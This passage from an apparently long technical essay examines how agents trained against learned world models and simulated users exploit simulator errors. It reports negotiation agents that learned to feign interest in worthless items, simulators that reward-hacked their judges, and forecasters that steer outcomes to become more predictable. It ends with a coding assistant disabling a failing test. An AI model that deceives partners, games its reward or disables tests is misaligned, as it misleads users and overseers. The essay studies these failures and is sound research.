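The formula can't be improved without further assumptions, because one constructed case reaches the limit exactly. Reversals are typically smaller. For two exploitable pairs of models with a horizon of 10, the largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, while the formula allowed for 8.79 and 8.52. So a horizon beyond the limit isn't necessarily dangerous, but the theorem no longer rules out a large reversal.

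The window of a lookahead reward works much like the effective horizon, but it cuts off later benefits suddenly instead of discounting them gradually.

### How often do agents exploit their models?

Some agents trained on learned models show little sign of exploitation. Janner and colleagues started each rollout from a situation the agent had actually encountered and simulated only a few steps ahead. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, lengthening the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training worked best. Single-step rollouts did nearly as well, but 200-step rollouts did worse, and at 500 steps the model was too inaccurate for the agent to learn effectively.

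Janner and colleagues also compared the trained Hopper policy's simulated and real returns and found them highly correlated. Across their tasks, the simulated returns tended to be too low, whereas exploiting the model's errors would make them too high. Short rollouts probably explain much of this result, but the researchers also kept retraining the model on new experience from the current policy.

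*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) optimises more directly against a world model. Its planner calculates how to adjust each planned action to raise the predicted return. Predicted and actual returns differed only slightly on Acrobot Swingup, in which the agent has to swing a two-part pendulum upright, although such a planner might be expected to find the model's errors quickly. The comparison covered three training runs with ten test episodes each. Spieler and Behnke suggest that the differences were small because the planner looks only a short way ahead and makes a new plan after every step, which lets it recover from a bad prediction.

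That is only one task, and they warn that models of other environments may be less accurate. They also examined an existing planning system on a harder task, making a simulated dog run. This system also estimates returns beyond the end of its rollouts, and those estimates were too high early in training and too low by the end.

A lookahead reward usually has the first of these protections but not the others. CollabLLM simulates only two turns ahead, but it starts from simulated conversations, and its simulator never learns from real users' responses to the new policy. The finished assistant also doesn't simulate the user again to make new plans. It can still respond to what the user says, but only with behaviour it learned from the simulator.

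Average accuracy is not a reliable sign of safety either. In *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that scored a perfect 21 at the video game Pong on a version where the screen sometimes went black. The normal game stood in for the world model, and the version with blackouts stood in for reality. In one game the agent's score fell to 15. The screen went black at 15 of roughly 1,860 time steps, but only two blackouts caused the drop, one of them more than 50 steps before the agent lost the point.

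To find the two blackouts, the researchers replayed the game with the model's predictions in place of the faulty steps and checked whether the score recovered. They tested large blocks of steps first, then split up only the blocks that affected the score.

The Pong agent had learned in a game without blackouts, so it was unprepared for them and did not exploit anything. But the experiment shows that a model can be right almost all the time and still fail to predict the agent's real score. A model can also be wrong in ways that make no difference, as it was in 13 of the 15 mismatches.

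### Repairing the model

One way to correct a world model is to collect more real data where it is wrong, but this can be expensive or dangerous. Other methods penalise the agent for entering situations where the model is uncertain. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) propose asking people to judge which simulated events are more realistic.

RENEW asks people which of two simulated events is more realistic, then adjusts the world model to make that event more probable. The question has to be about realism because asking which agent did better can reinforce exploits. Suppose one simulated agent walks through a maze in seven steps, while another reaches the goal in three by passing through a wall. People will choose the first as more realistic, but they may choose the second as the better performance. To save effort, RENEW trains several copies of the model and concentrates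 the questions on situations where the copies disagree.

In 10-by-10 mazes, the original model predicted 87.6% of moves correctly. Its accuracy rose to 93.2% after 1,600 comparisons about randomly chosen situations, or to 97.2% with RENEW's targeted questions. In 20-by-20 mazes, the advantage of targeted questions was smaller, at 94.9% against 93.2% for random ones. In the puzzle game Sokoban, targeted questions improved the model, while random ones made it worse.

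Comparisons contain much less information than direct observations. A model trained from scratch needed about a million comparisons to learn as much as it did from 1,000 observed moves. A program that knew the correct answers made all the comparisons, so the results don't show how well human judgments would work.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured the model's errors and uncertainty but did not train an agent in the repaired model and test it in the real maze. Fewer errors should give an agent less to exploit, but the Pong result suggests that this depends on which errors remain.

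### From physics to people

The argument about selection applies to simulated people as well as to simulated fireballs. A user simulator will score some replies too highly, and training will favour them. The definition of exploitation also applies, since it needs only two policies and their returns. Starting rollouts from real situations and keeping them short should help for the same reasons as in robotics.

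The safe horizon is much less useful. It depends on the model's worst error in any situation, and a user simulator is bound to be badly wrong about some users. It also treats different wordings as different events, so if a simulated user writes "my budget is £600" where real users would write "about 600 quid", the formula counts this as a large error even if it makes no difference to the conversation. As δ approaches 1, the safe horizon falls to 1 + ε, so for small ε it guarantees little beyond a single step.

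Errors about people are also harder to spot. Almost anyone can see that an agent should not pass through a wall. In the laptop example, every simulated conversation is realistic, because some users do answer the question, but the simulation has the wrong proportion of users answering. Nobody could discover this by judging one conversation at a time, so RENEW's method would need additional information, such as how often real users answer.

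People also change in response to the agent, unlike the laws of physics. Users who are asked many clarifying questions may start writing fuller requests or learn to ignore the questions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* mentions a well-known version of this problem in economics, the Lucas critique of 1976, which is that a policy based on a model of people's behaviour can fail because people adapt to the policy. Using the trained assistant can therefore make a simulator inaccurate, even if it was accurate when training started.

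This makes it more important to check results outside the simulation. *Physical AI* (2026), a review of AI systems that act in the physical world, recommends testing agents independently in the real environment instead of relying on their simulated returns. Ha and Schmidhuber did this for Doom by running 100 more games per controller. Testing an assistant this way means recruiting people and often waiting to find out whether its help was any good.

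## Do dialogue agents exploit their simulated partners?

In an early comparison of simulated and real partners, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained agents to negotiate with a simulated partner and then had them negotiate with people. The agents did far better against the simulation. The reasons are easier to trace than in most later work because every negotiation ends with a points score.

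### Bargaining over books, hats and balls

Two players see the same pool of five to seven items (books, hats and balls) and exchange messages to divide it. Each player has private values for the items, which total 10 points across the pool. At least one item is always worth points to both players, so they can't both get 10. If they fail to agree, or record different versions of the deal, both score zero.

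Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 negotiations between people and trained a small neural network to imitate them. The network learned to predict both sides' messages, so it could negotiate and also simulate its partner. They then tried two ways to make it score more points.

One method was reinforcement learning, in which the agent held 4,086 complete negotiations with a frozen copy of the imitation network, and training reinforced its messages when its final score was above average. The researchers froze the partner because the messages drifted away from human language when both networks kept learning.

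The other was to plan each message with rollouts:

1. The agent writes 10 candidate messages.
2. For each candidate, the network simulates five continuations to the end of the negotiation, writing both sides' messages.
3. Each continuation earns the points that the agent would get from the resulting deal, multiplied by the network's estimate of how likely that deal is.
4. The agent sends the candidate with the highest average.

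This average is calculated like a lookahead reward, but the agent used it to plan during a negotiation, not to train. Training gave all the agent's messages credit for the outcome of the whole dialogue. The experiment is therefore evidence about optimising against a simulated partner, and only indirectly about lookahead rewards.

### High scores in simulation, failed deals with people

Each agent negotiated with the imitation network and with people recruited online, who believed their partner was human. The scores below count a failed negotiation as zero.

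| Agent | Score against model (agent–partner) | Deals with model (%) | Score against people (agent–partner) | Deals with people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4–5.5 | 87.9 | 4.7–5.8 | 76.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1–4.2 | 89.9 | 4.3–5.0 | 67.3 |
| Rollouts | 7.3–5.1 | 92.9 | 5.2–5.4 | 72.1 |
| Both | 8.3–4.2 | 94.4 | 4.6–4.2 | 57.2 |

Against the model, the agent with both methods scored almost twice as much as its partner. Against people, it scored 4.6 to their 4.2. The imitation agent had scored 4.7 against people, so optimisation didn't improve the agent's own score with them, but it lowered theirs by 1.6 points.

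The results also contain a reversed ranking, the characteristic sign of model exploitation. Adding reinforcement learning to rollouts raised the agent's score from 7.3 to 8.3 in simulation but lowered it from 5.2 to 4.6 with people. The published scores have no margins of error, so I would not rely on a difference of 0.1 or 0.2, but the full-point gain in simulation clearly did not carry over to people.

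Rollouts alone did help with human partners, probably because a planner starts again from what the person has actually said and can change course when a demand fails.

### A bad model, or hard bargaining?

Two explanations seem plausible. The partner model may not have matched how people behave, so the agent learned tactics that work only on the model. Or the agent may have learned to bargain hard, and people refused to put up with it.

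To help test this, we can split the score into the share of negotiations closed and the average points per deal. With the model, the agent with both methods closed 94.4% of negotiations and averaged 8.8 points per deal. With people, it closed 57.2%, but it still got most of what it wanted in those deals, averaging 8.0 points. The lower closing rate accounts for 80% to 88% of the drop in its score, depending on which factor we change first.

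That favours hard bargaining, and the transcripts are consistent with this. The agent's conversations with people averaged 7.2 turns, compared with 5.3 for the imitation agent. Lewis and colleagues report that people often preferred walking away with nothing to giving in to an uncompromising opponent.

However, hard bargaining scored well in training only because the model wrongly predicted how people would respond to it. People who negotiated with each other reached a deal 80.1% of the time, while the imitation network and its own copy did so 87.9% of the time. The simulated partner was too willing to compromise, so the agent had no reason to soften its demands. If the model had predicted refusals correctly, they would have lowered the agent's simulated score, and training would have discouraged the hard bargaining that caused them. The two explanations describe the same failure, since the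 model's most damaging mistake was about how people respond to hard bargaining.

Some tactics look more like exploits in the narrow sense. The agents rephrased the same demand turn after turn, which worked better on the model than on people. They also often opened a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which human partners found frustrating. In the human dialogues, such words usually came at the end, and partners rarely kept negotiating after them. The simulated partner probably learned this pattern, so sounding agreeable made an offer more likely to be accepted.

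The average of 8.0 points per deal may overstate the agent's skill, because the negotiations that ended in a deal were presumably the easier ones, with more compliant partners or less conflict over the items. But some of the skill was probably real, because in 82.4% of the agent's deals with people, neither side could have done better without the other doing worse, compared with 66.2% for the imitation agent.

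### Feigned interest in worthless items

Lewis and colleagues found many cases where an agent showed interest in an item that was worth nothing to it, then "compromised" by giving the item up. In one negotiation, an agent and a person had to divide four books, two hats and a ball. The agent valued only the hats, at 5 points each. It first offered the person the ball and asked for everything else. When the person refused, the agent said that it needed the hats and the person could have the rest. The person accepted, and the agent scored 10 out of 10 while the person got 6.

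Nobody programmed the agents to make false concessions. The people in the training data were generally honest, so a network that only imitates them will seldom produce a deceptive message. But the reward depended only on points, and a false concession can earn an agent more of them.

Lewis and colleagues describe the agents as having learned to deceive, though how far this counts as deception is debatable. Asking for everything is also an ordinary opening bid, and they give no rate for the behaviour, so we can't tell how much more common optimisation made it.

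Feigning interest also differs from the repeated demands in that it worked on a real person. With a more accurate partner model, an agent would learn to stop repeating itself but not to stop feigning interest, and it might even learn to feign interest more convincingly. To discourage the tactic, the designer would have to change the scorer so that misleading the partner lowers the score.

### Exploiting a predictable customer

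The negotiating agents were tiny by current standards, but their successors have a similar problem. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained customer-service agents that talk to a simulated customer and change records in a database. The scorer compares the database with the correct final version. Pleasant conversation earns no reward by itself, so an agent can game the score only through the customer, for example by drawing out hints that a real customer would not give.

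Zeng and colleagues trained two agents from Qwen-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, using a simulated customer played by the language model DeepSeek-V3.2. The two training runs differed only in the simulator's temperature, or randomness, which was 0.1 in one and 1.0 in the other. The researchers then tested both agents with DeepSeek-V3.2 and with GPT-4.1, which had not been used as a customer in training.

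The agent trained at 0.1 learned faster and earned more reward throughout training. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, its test scores stayed high. With GPT-4.1, its score on retail tasks peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The agent trained at 1.0 earned less reward in training, but its scores with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved and ended higher than the first agent's.

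A developer who watched only the training reward would have chosen the wrong agent, much as in the Doom experiment.

Temperature has a large effect on how predictable a simulator is. If a language model gives an option probability p at a temperature of 1, then at temperature T it gives the option a probability proportional to p^(1/T). Suppose a certain leading question gets a helpful hint from the simulated customer 60% of the time and a vague answer 40% of the time. At a temperature of 0.1, those odds of 1.5 to 1 become 1.5¹⁰ to 1, or about 58 to 1, so the hint arrives 98% of the time. (In practice, the temperature applies to each word fragment rather than to the whole reply, but the effect is similar.)

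Suppose the leading question succeeds 90% of the time when the hint arrives and 20% of the time when it doesn't, while a plain question succeeds 70% of the time either way.

| Simulator temperature | Leading question | Plain question |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| 1.0 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

Training favours the leading question at 0.1 but the plain question at 1.0, because the leading question then fails too often. Varied replies help because tactics that depend on one particular response become unreliable, and the agent gets practice with other responses.

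Variety can't add behaviour the simulator lacks, though. If a simulated customer never loses patience, raising the temperature will mostly produce more varied replies that are still patient.

Zeng and colleagues infer from the pattern of scores that the agent exploited the simulator. Lack of practice could explain part of this pattern, since an agent that has met only one style of customer may do badly with another without having learned to exploit the first. The fall after step 700 is harder to explain this way, because further training made the agent worse with GPT-4.1. The headline result of *LOGIGEN*, a 79.5% success rate, comes from an agent trained at a temperature of 1.0 but tested with DeepSeek-V3.2, which also played the customer in training.

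### Tricks, or too little practice?

A broader set of cross-tests helps separate the two possibilities. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* also tested its two trained assistants with each other's simulated users, one role-playing and one fine-tuned. It added another fine-tuned simulator, based on later conversations with different chatbots, that no assistant had trained with. Language models judged the conversations, and the scores below run from 0 to 100.

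| User in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with role-playing user | Trained with fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned, new to all | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the role-playing user gained 20 points with that user and only 12 with the others. The researchers suspect it had adapted to a narrow range of the simulator's habits.

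The assistant trained with a role-playing user did no better with that user than the assistant trained with a fine-tuned user. It should have done better if it had found tricks that work only on the role-playing user, so its problem looks more like too little practice. The role-playing user is easy to please, so high scores with it are weak evidence of an assistant's skill. The fine-tuned user withholds information and says ambiguous things, and the gap between the two assistants widened as conversations with it went on.

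The role-play-trained assistant also did better in simulated tests than with people. It gained 12 points even with unfamiliar simulators, yet the people who tried it liked it no better than the untrained version. This may be partly because the people were writing documents, while the simulated users had all sorts of tasks. The judges may also have contributed, because the cross-tests used the same two judge models that had supplied the training reward. Testing with a new simulator can show whether an assistant has adapted to the old simulator, but not whether it has adapted to the judge.

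### Do less forthcoming users make better training partners?

If simulated users are too helpful, an obvious remedy is to make them less helpful. *Not Every User Says It All* tests this directly by splitting each reply from a simulated customer into sentences and randomly replacing some of them with "[inaudible]". The customer's goals and knowledge stay the same, so the test changes only how much of each reply reaches the agent.

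They trained agents with customers who lost 0%, 20% or 40% of their sentences and tested every agent with every kind of customer. The table gives success rates for the larger of their two models, Qwen3.5-4B, on retail customer service and on travel and restaurant bookings.

| Trained with | Retail, all heard (%) | Retail, 40% lost (%) | Bookings, all heard (%) | Bookings, 40% lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
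| No training | 46.7 | 32.0 | 77.3 | 69.0 |
| All heard | 53.9 | 41.2 | 85.5 | 74.6 |
| 40% lost | 47.1 | 39.2 | 85.9 | 74.8 |

Every agent did worse when sentences were lost, and training with lost sentences did not make up for it. On retail tasks, agents trained with incomplete customers did worse than the agent trained with complete ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, by an average of 7.2 points. On booking tasks, the differences were within the variation between repeated runs. Mixing the two kinds of customer during training, or gradually increasing the number of lost sentences, gave no clear improvement either.

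When the researchers told booking agents that replies might be incomplete, the agents asked roughly five times as often after a lost sentence, but their success rate barely moved, so asking too rarely doesn't explain their failures. The timing of the question mattered more. The researchers took 150 conversations in which a needed detail seemed to be missing and reran each from that point with different next steps. Asking the customer to repeat at that point recovered 41% of the gain from restoring the lost reply (25% on the conversations that passed a later check). Asking whenever anything was inaudible recovered 12%.

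The agents needed to learn which missing details mattered, but the standard training method couldn't teach them this because it gives every turn in a conversation the same credit. A well-timed question gets no more credit than a pointless repeated search, and training even penalises the question if the conversation still fails because of the missing detail.

The researchers then changed how they assigned credit. Before each action, the agent wrote down what the task required, what was missing and what it had tried. Training compared turns from different conversations in which the agent was in the same position. With this method, the 4B agent trained on incomplete customers completed 81.5% of bookings with such customers, up from 74.8%. An agent trained this way only on complete customers completed 80.8%, so the change in credit assignment helped more than training on incomplete customers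 did.

This is mildly encouraging for lookahead rewards, which also give each reply its own credit, although the researchers did not test one. It gives less support to the idea that a harder simulator must be a better one, because removing sentences makes the task harder without correcting anything the simulator gets wrong about people. The simulated customer remained fully cooperative and would never have walked out on the negotiating agents of 2017. Real users also don't leave an "[inaudible]" marker where they omit something, so the tests are more informative about bad phone lines than about users who say little.

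### Making simulated users more human

Simulated users still tend to be too easy. In *MIMESIS*, a fixed agent based on GPT-5.5 completed 63.6% of customer-service tasks with real users, but between 82.4% and 84.4% when leading language models played the user. With small models that had no special training, the rate was about 15 points lower than with real users. Purpose-built simulators came closer, within 10.3 points of the rate for real users.

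The simplest way to build a realistic user simulator is to fine-tune a language model to predict what real users wrote next, as the Berkeley researchers did. This may also be the only way to benefit from a larger simulator. In their experiments, moving from a 14-billion- to a 32-billion-parameter role-player made no significant difference to the trained assistant. With fine-tuned simulators of the same two sizes, the assistant trained with the larger one beat the assistant trained with the smaller one in 56.8% of comparisons on a benchmark of real users' tasks. Without human data to learn from, a bigger model may write more fluently as a user but not behave more like one.

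Three systems from 2026 go beyond predicting the next message, and each rewards a different kind of resemblance to people.

*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a simulated reply for being hard to tell from the real one. A judge model sees a user's earlier messages and two replies, one real and one simulated, and rates from 1 to 7 which looks more like the person's, with 7 meaning the simulated one does. This allows for the many different things the same person could have said. In a test, 360 people mistook the simulated reply for the real one 57% of the time in chats and 50% in Reddit discussions; chance would be 50%. The test covered single replies, so it doesn't show whether the simulator would give up on a frustrating conversation at the right moment.

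Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) target that kind of decision in *TRACER*. They trained on real conversations between customers and merchants, where success means the customer hands over contact details. Their reward depends on whether a simulated customer ends up as interested as the real one did, and whether the interest rose and fell in a similar order. It allows differences in pace but penalises conversations of the wrong length. A language model assigned the interest scores from the transcripts, without any reports from the customers.

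About 51% of the real customers gave their details, compared with 50.5% of those played by the simulator. When general-purpose models played the same customers, the rate ranged from 5.8% to 79.7%. Annotators who were shown a real and a simulated conversation picked out the human one 49.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues then used the simulator to rank seven existing assistants by how many customers they persuaded. The ranking closely matched the one obtained when people played the customers (a correlation of 0.955).

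*MIMESIS* trains a user simulator in three stages. Its developers, mostly at Meta, first trained it on users' messages, then on people's own accounts of why they sent a message and what they thought of the answer. Finally, they rewarded it for success on a range of simulation tasks, including naturally displaying 13 habits found in real users. These habits include hiding the criteria for a good answer, changing those criteria partway through and refusing to clarify.

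Across eight kinds of task and nine unfamiliar simulated users, agents trained with the simulator scored 29.5 on average, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, and they did better with all nine. These difficult users made better training partners, unlike the ones with missing sentences. The comparison changed the whole simulator, so the 13 habits may not have caused the improvement, but modelling difficulty on real people seems more promising than adding it at random.

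| Source | What the simulator learns to match | Trained an assistant? | Tried that assistant with people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* | Real users' next messages | Yes | Yes, 283 people |
| Wang and colleagues | Replies that pass for a given user's | No | No |
| Chen and colleagues | The course and outcome of real conversations | No | No |
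| *MIMESIS* | Messages, stated thoughts and difficult habits | Yes | No, nine other simulators |

The simplest simulator thus has the best evidence behind it. The newer ones resemble people more closely on several measures, but it is not yet known whether they also produce assistants that people prefer.

### When the simulator games its own reward

A simulator trained by reinforcement learning can also exploit errors in whatever scores it. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues found that the judge rated some simulated replies as more human than real ones. They treated this as reward hacking and capped the reward, so that any rating above 5 out of 7 counts as a 5. The cap removes the incentive to score above 5, but it may not have removed the effect entirely, since people in the chat test also chose the simulated reply over the real one more often than chance.

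In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) report a cruder exploit. They trained a small network, the discriminator, to tell real users' messages from simulated ones, and rewarded the simulator when the discriminator classified its messages as real. Against a fixed discriminator, the simulator reached the maximum reward within 75 training steps by writing much longer messages over fewer turns, which is not how people usually chat.

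To solve this, they retrained the discriminator every 25 steps on the simulator's latest output, so each new trick soon stopped working. In 46.2% of conversations, the final simulator covered its assigned task, ended the conversation properly and passed for human on at least one of three tests. The best earlier simulator did so in 14.1%.

Regularly updating the user simulator would protect an assistant's training in the same way, but it would be far more expensive. It would require collecting real replies to the new assistant, whereas the discriminator can learn from existing examples of human behaviour.

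## When does the reward favour futures that are easy to score?

Some simulated futures score well for reasons that have little to do with how good they are for the user. A better user simulator won't necessarily fix this, because the problem can come from how the trainer turns futures into a reward. A future can be "easy to score" in at least four senses, and lookahead rewards favour each kind under a different condition.

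| The future is... | This raises the reward when... | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | the designer penalises uncertainty or rewards accurate forecasts | Derived; observed in a toy forecasting experiment |
| Short | length costs points, and the saving exceeds any loss of quality | Shorter conversations observed; harm only derived |
| Visible to the scorer | its benefits fall inside the window and its costs fall outside | Derived |
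| Generously judged | the scorer overrates it by more than it overrates the alternatives | Observed in training against a judge model |

"Derived" means that the effect follows from the mathematics, and "observed" means that researchers have seen it in a trained system.

### A plain average ignores uncertainty

Suppose one reply always leads to a score of 0.6, while another leads to a score of 1 in 60% of futures and 0 in the rest. Both have a lookahead reward of 0.6. The average score depends only on the scores and their probabilities, so a reply gets no extra reward for making the future predictable.

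This holds for the scores themselves, but not always for whatever they measure. If a scorer gives full marks to any document above a certain standard, a reliably adequate draft will beat a gamble between a brilliant one and a poor one. Averaging the scores is still neutral, but the brilliant draft scores no higher than the adequate one.

### Penalties on uncertainty

Designers sometimes add a bonus for predictability to stop agents exploiting a faulty world model. The best-known methods come from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of records. The agent can't try anything out, so if the world model overrates an action, no new experience will correct the error.

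Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward at every step:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here u(s, a) estimates how wrong the model might be about what follows action a in situation s, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Yu and colleagues proved that if u is never smaller than the model's true error, and λ is large enough, a policy's penalised return in the simulation can't exceed its real return. Training then raises a guaranteed minimum for the policy's real return, instead of an estimate that may be too high.

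In practice, nobody knows the model's true error, so Yu and colleagues train several networks, each of which predicts a range of possible next situations, and use the largest predicted standard deviation as u. This also penalises real randomness. Even if a network correctly predicts that a coin will land heads half the time, its prediction will have a large standard deviation.

A penalty like this could change what a dialogue assistant learns. Suppose one reply scores 1 in 70% of futures and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.46, while another always scores 0.6. If the trainer subtracts half the standard deviation (λ = 0.5), the uncertain reply drops to 0.47 and ranks below the other, although its average score is higher. Any λ above about 0.22 has the same effect.

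*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) instead penalises disagreement between models. It trains four models and compares their predictions of the next situation. If any two differ by more than a threshold, the rollout moves to a halt state with a large negative reward and stays there. If all four models predict a fair coin, there is no penalty, so this method favours familiar futures over merely predictable ones. It can still be too cautious, because a model may be accurate where the method can't confirm it. An assistant trained this way might avoid unusual requests that it could have handled.

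Both methods improve the performance of simulated robots. MOPO's penalty raised the average score on 11 of 12 standard datasets, but cut it from 56.0 to 23.7 on the other. In another test, a four-legged robot had to run at an angle, although the records showed it running straight ahead. It scored 2,531 with the penalty and 14 without. Kidambi and colleagues found that performance often fell after a few hundred training steps without a penalty, but that with a penalty it was stable and the simulated return never greatly exceeded the real return.

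Penalising disagreement seems better than penalising randomness. *A Model-Based Solution to the Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Coordination Problem* (2023) compared the two in a simulated robot task with no randomness, and the disagreement penalty did significantly better in three of four settings. However, *One Risk to Rule Them All* (2022) deliberately steers agents away from both unfamiliar and random outcomes, which may suit applications where a bad result is much worse than a mediocre one.

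CollabLLM's reward doesn't penalise uncertainty. If a developer added a penalty on the spread of scores, it would tend to discourage open questions, because their results depend on what the user says. Disagreement between several user simulators would be a better warning sign, but it wouldn't reveal errors they all share. For example, if every simulator plays an unusually patient user, a tenth question will appear harmless in all of them.

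### Forecasters that can affect the outcome

Rewarding accurate forecasts also favours predictable futures. Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) popularised this concern through a forecasting machine, apparently built only to be accurate, whose forecasts begin to shape events. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* quotes a passage in which a character imagines the machine favouring a horrible future because that future is predictable.

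Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability p and is penalised by the squared error, which is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. If the true probability is q, the best forecast is p = q, and the expected error is q(1 − q). For an event with a probability of 0.5, that is 0.25. If the forecaster can steer a decision so that the probability becomes 0.9, its expected error falls to 0.09, even though it is no better at forecasting. Lowering the probability to 0.1 would reduce the error by the same amount.

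Squared error is a proper scoring rule, meaning an honest forecast gets the best expected score as long as forecasts can't affect events. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when they can. It calls a forecast a fixed point if it is still accurate after being announced. In one example, a newspaper's AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points. The expected squared error is 0.09 for the 10% and 90% forecasts and 0.24 for the 60% forecast. Among these fixed points, the scoring rule favours those where a run is very unlikely or very likely over the one where it is more uncertain.

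The best-scoring forecast may not be honest. Suppose an event has a 60% chance if the forecast is 60%, and every 10 points added to the forecast raise the real chance by 5 points. A forecast of 60% is accurate and has an expected squared error of 0.24. A forecast of 100% raises the real chance to 80%, so it is off by 20 points, but its expected squared error is only 0.20.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that cases like this exist for every strictly proper scoring rule, and that under fairly mild assumptions the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point. For a yes-or-no question, a designer can choose a rule that makes the best forecast as close to accurate as they like, but a mistake near one probability may then matter far more than the same mistake near another. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee such accuracy.

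A forecaster with this incentive won't necessarily act on it. John Maxwell's *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019) argues that a forecasting system could have a machine called the Predict-O-Matic in its model of the world without recognising that machine as itself. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if each training update moves the forecast towards the observed outcomes and treats those outcomes as fixed, training can settle on accurate forecasts without favouring those that make outcomes more predictable. The danger arises when training gives a forecast credit for changing the outcome, or when the system itself searches for the forecast that will score best.

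Unlike a forecaster, an agent trained on a lookahead reward is rewarded for the average score of the simulated futures, not for accuracy. A reply that makes the user's next move easier to predict raises the reward only if it also raises that average. The user simulator is a forecaster, but developers usually train it on past conversations, which its predictions can't change. The Predict-O-Matic problem therefore doesn't automatically carry over to lookahead rewards.

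The reward could favour futures that are easy to score if the developer used a forecaster to choose actions and then trained it on the results. Hudson (2025) analyses this arrangement in *Joint Scoring Rules*. A decision-maker asks for a forecast for each action and takes the action with the best forecast. In one example, the first action has a 50% chance of success and the second has a 25% chance. If the forecaster reports both chances honestly, the decision-maker chooses the first action and the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster falsely gives the first action a 20% chance but reports the second honestly, the decision-maker chooses the second and the expected error is only 0.19. The false forecast isn't penalised because the decision-maker never takes the first action.

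Hudson's remedy is to use at least two forecasters and score each on its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the decision towards a predictable action, because doing so helps every forecaster equally. Hudson proved that, with a suitable rule for combining the forecasts, the decision-maker always chooses the best action once no forecaster can gain by changing its forecasts. The proof assumes all the forecasters know the true probabilities.

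Hudson also tested the remedy, competing forecasters, in a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Without competition, the forecasts became very accurate for the chosen action, but their accuracy across all actions improved at first and then fell sharply. The decision-maker's results stopped improving at the same time. With competition, both accuracy and results kept improving. Hudson built in the incentive by training the forecaster on its influence over the decision, so the experiment shows that the remedy can work but not how often the problem would arise by itself.

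Hudson's warning about training an AI system on the predicted outcomes of its proposed actions applies directly to lookahead rewards. A developer may want to train this way because the system can carry out only one of those actions. If the forecaster has learned to steer decisions, this training would teach the system to propose actions that are easy to predict. Competition between forecasters doesn't solve this alone, because it gives them little reason to be accurate about actions that nobody takes. Hudson therefore suggests that the decision-maker sometimes choose at random among the acceptable actions, so that the forecast for any of them might be tested.

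Competition could also give a forecaster a new reason to cause surprises, if it only has to beat its rivals and can affect events other than through its forecasts. Similarly, a trader in a betting market can profit by secretly bringing about an event that others think unlikely. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* describes a dubious 2017 poll that showed the musician Kid Rock ahead in a US Senate race. The price of a bet on his opponent fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 cents, so anyone who knew the poll was fake could have bought the bet cheaply.

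### Picking the best of several noisy estimates

Lookahead rewards can also favour uncertain futures when the trainer estimates each reply's value from a few rollouts and keeps only the reply with the highest estimate.

Suppose ten candidate replies are equally good, and the scores of their simulated futures are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3. With five rollouts per reply, each average score has a standard error of 0.3/√5, or about 0.13. The highest of ten independent normal values is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning reply is overrated by about 0.21. This happens even if the simulator and scorer are perfect, because the average scores vary by chance. More rollouts reduce this error, to about 0.07 with 50 per reply, but they don't reduce the systematic simulator errors discussed earlier.

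If every reply is equally uncertain, the trainer only overestimates how good the winner is. Now suppose that one reply always scores 0.6, while the other nine average 0.5 and vary as before. About 90% of the time, at least one of the nine will score above 0.6, so the trainer will usually choose a reply that is worse on average because its outcomes vary more.

How much this affects training depends on the algorithm:

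- If the assistant learns to imitate the winning replies, it learns to prefer uncertain ones.
- If the trainer pairs the best reply with the worst, as in some forms of DPO, the uncertain replies fill both places. The lucky ones become good examples and the unlucky ones bad examples, so the effects partly cancel. The reliable reply rarely appears in the training data at all.
- If the algorithm uses every reply's score in proportion, the random errors average out over many examples.

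These results follow from standard statistics. Wu and colleagues trained versions of CollabLLM by imitation and by DPO, but they didn't report whether either learned to prefer replies with more varied outcomes.

A trainer can get a fair estimate of the winner's value by scoring it again with fresh rollouts. This reveals the overrating but doesn't change the choice, so it is better to run the extra rollouts on all the leading candidates before choosing between them.

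### Costs that arrive after the window closes

A short window leaves out later harms as well as later benefits. Suppose a user asks a coding assistant to deal with a failing test. The assistant can look for the cause, or it can disable the test, which pleases the user until the program crashes.

| Reply | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Total over two turns | Total over three turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
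| Switch off the test | 1 | 1 | −3 | 2 | −1 |
| Look for the cause | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

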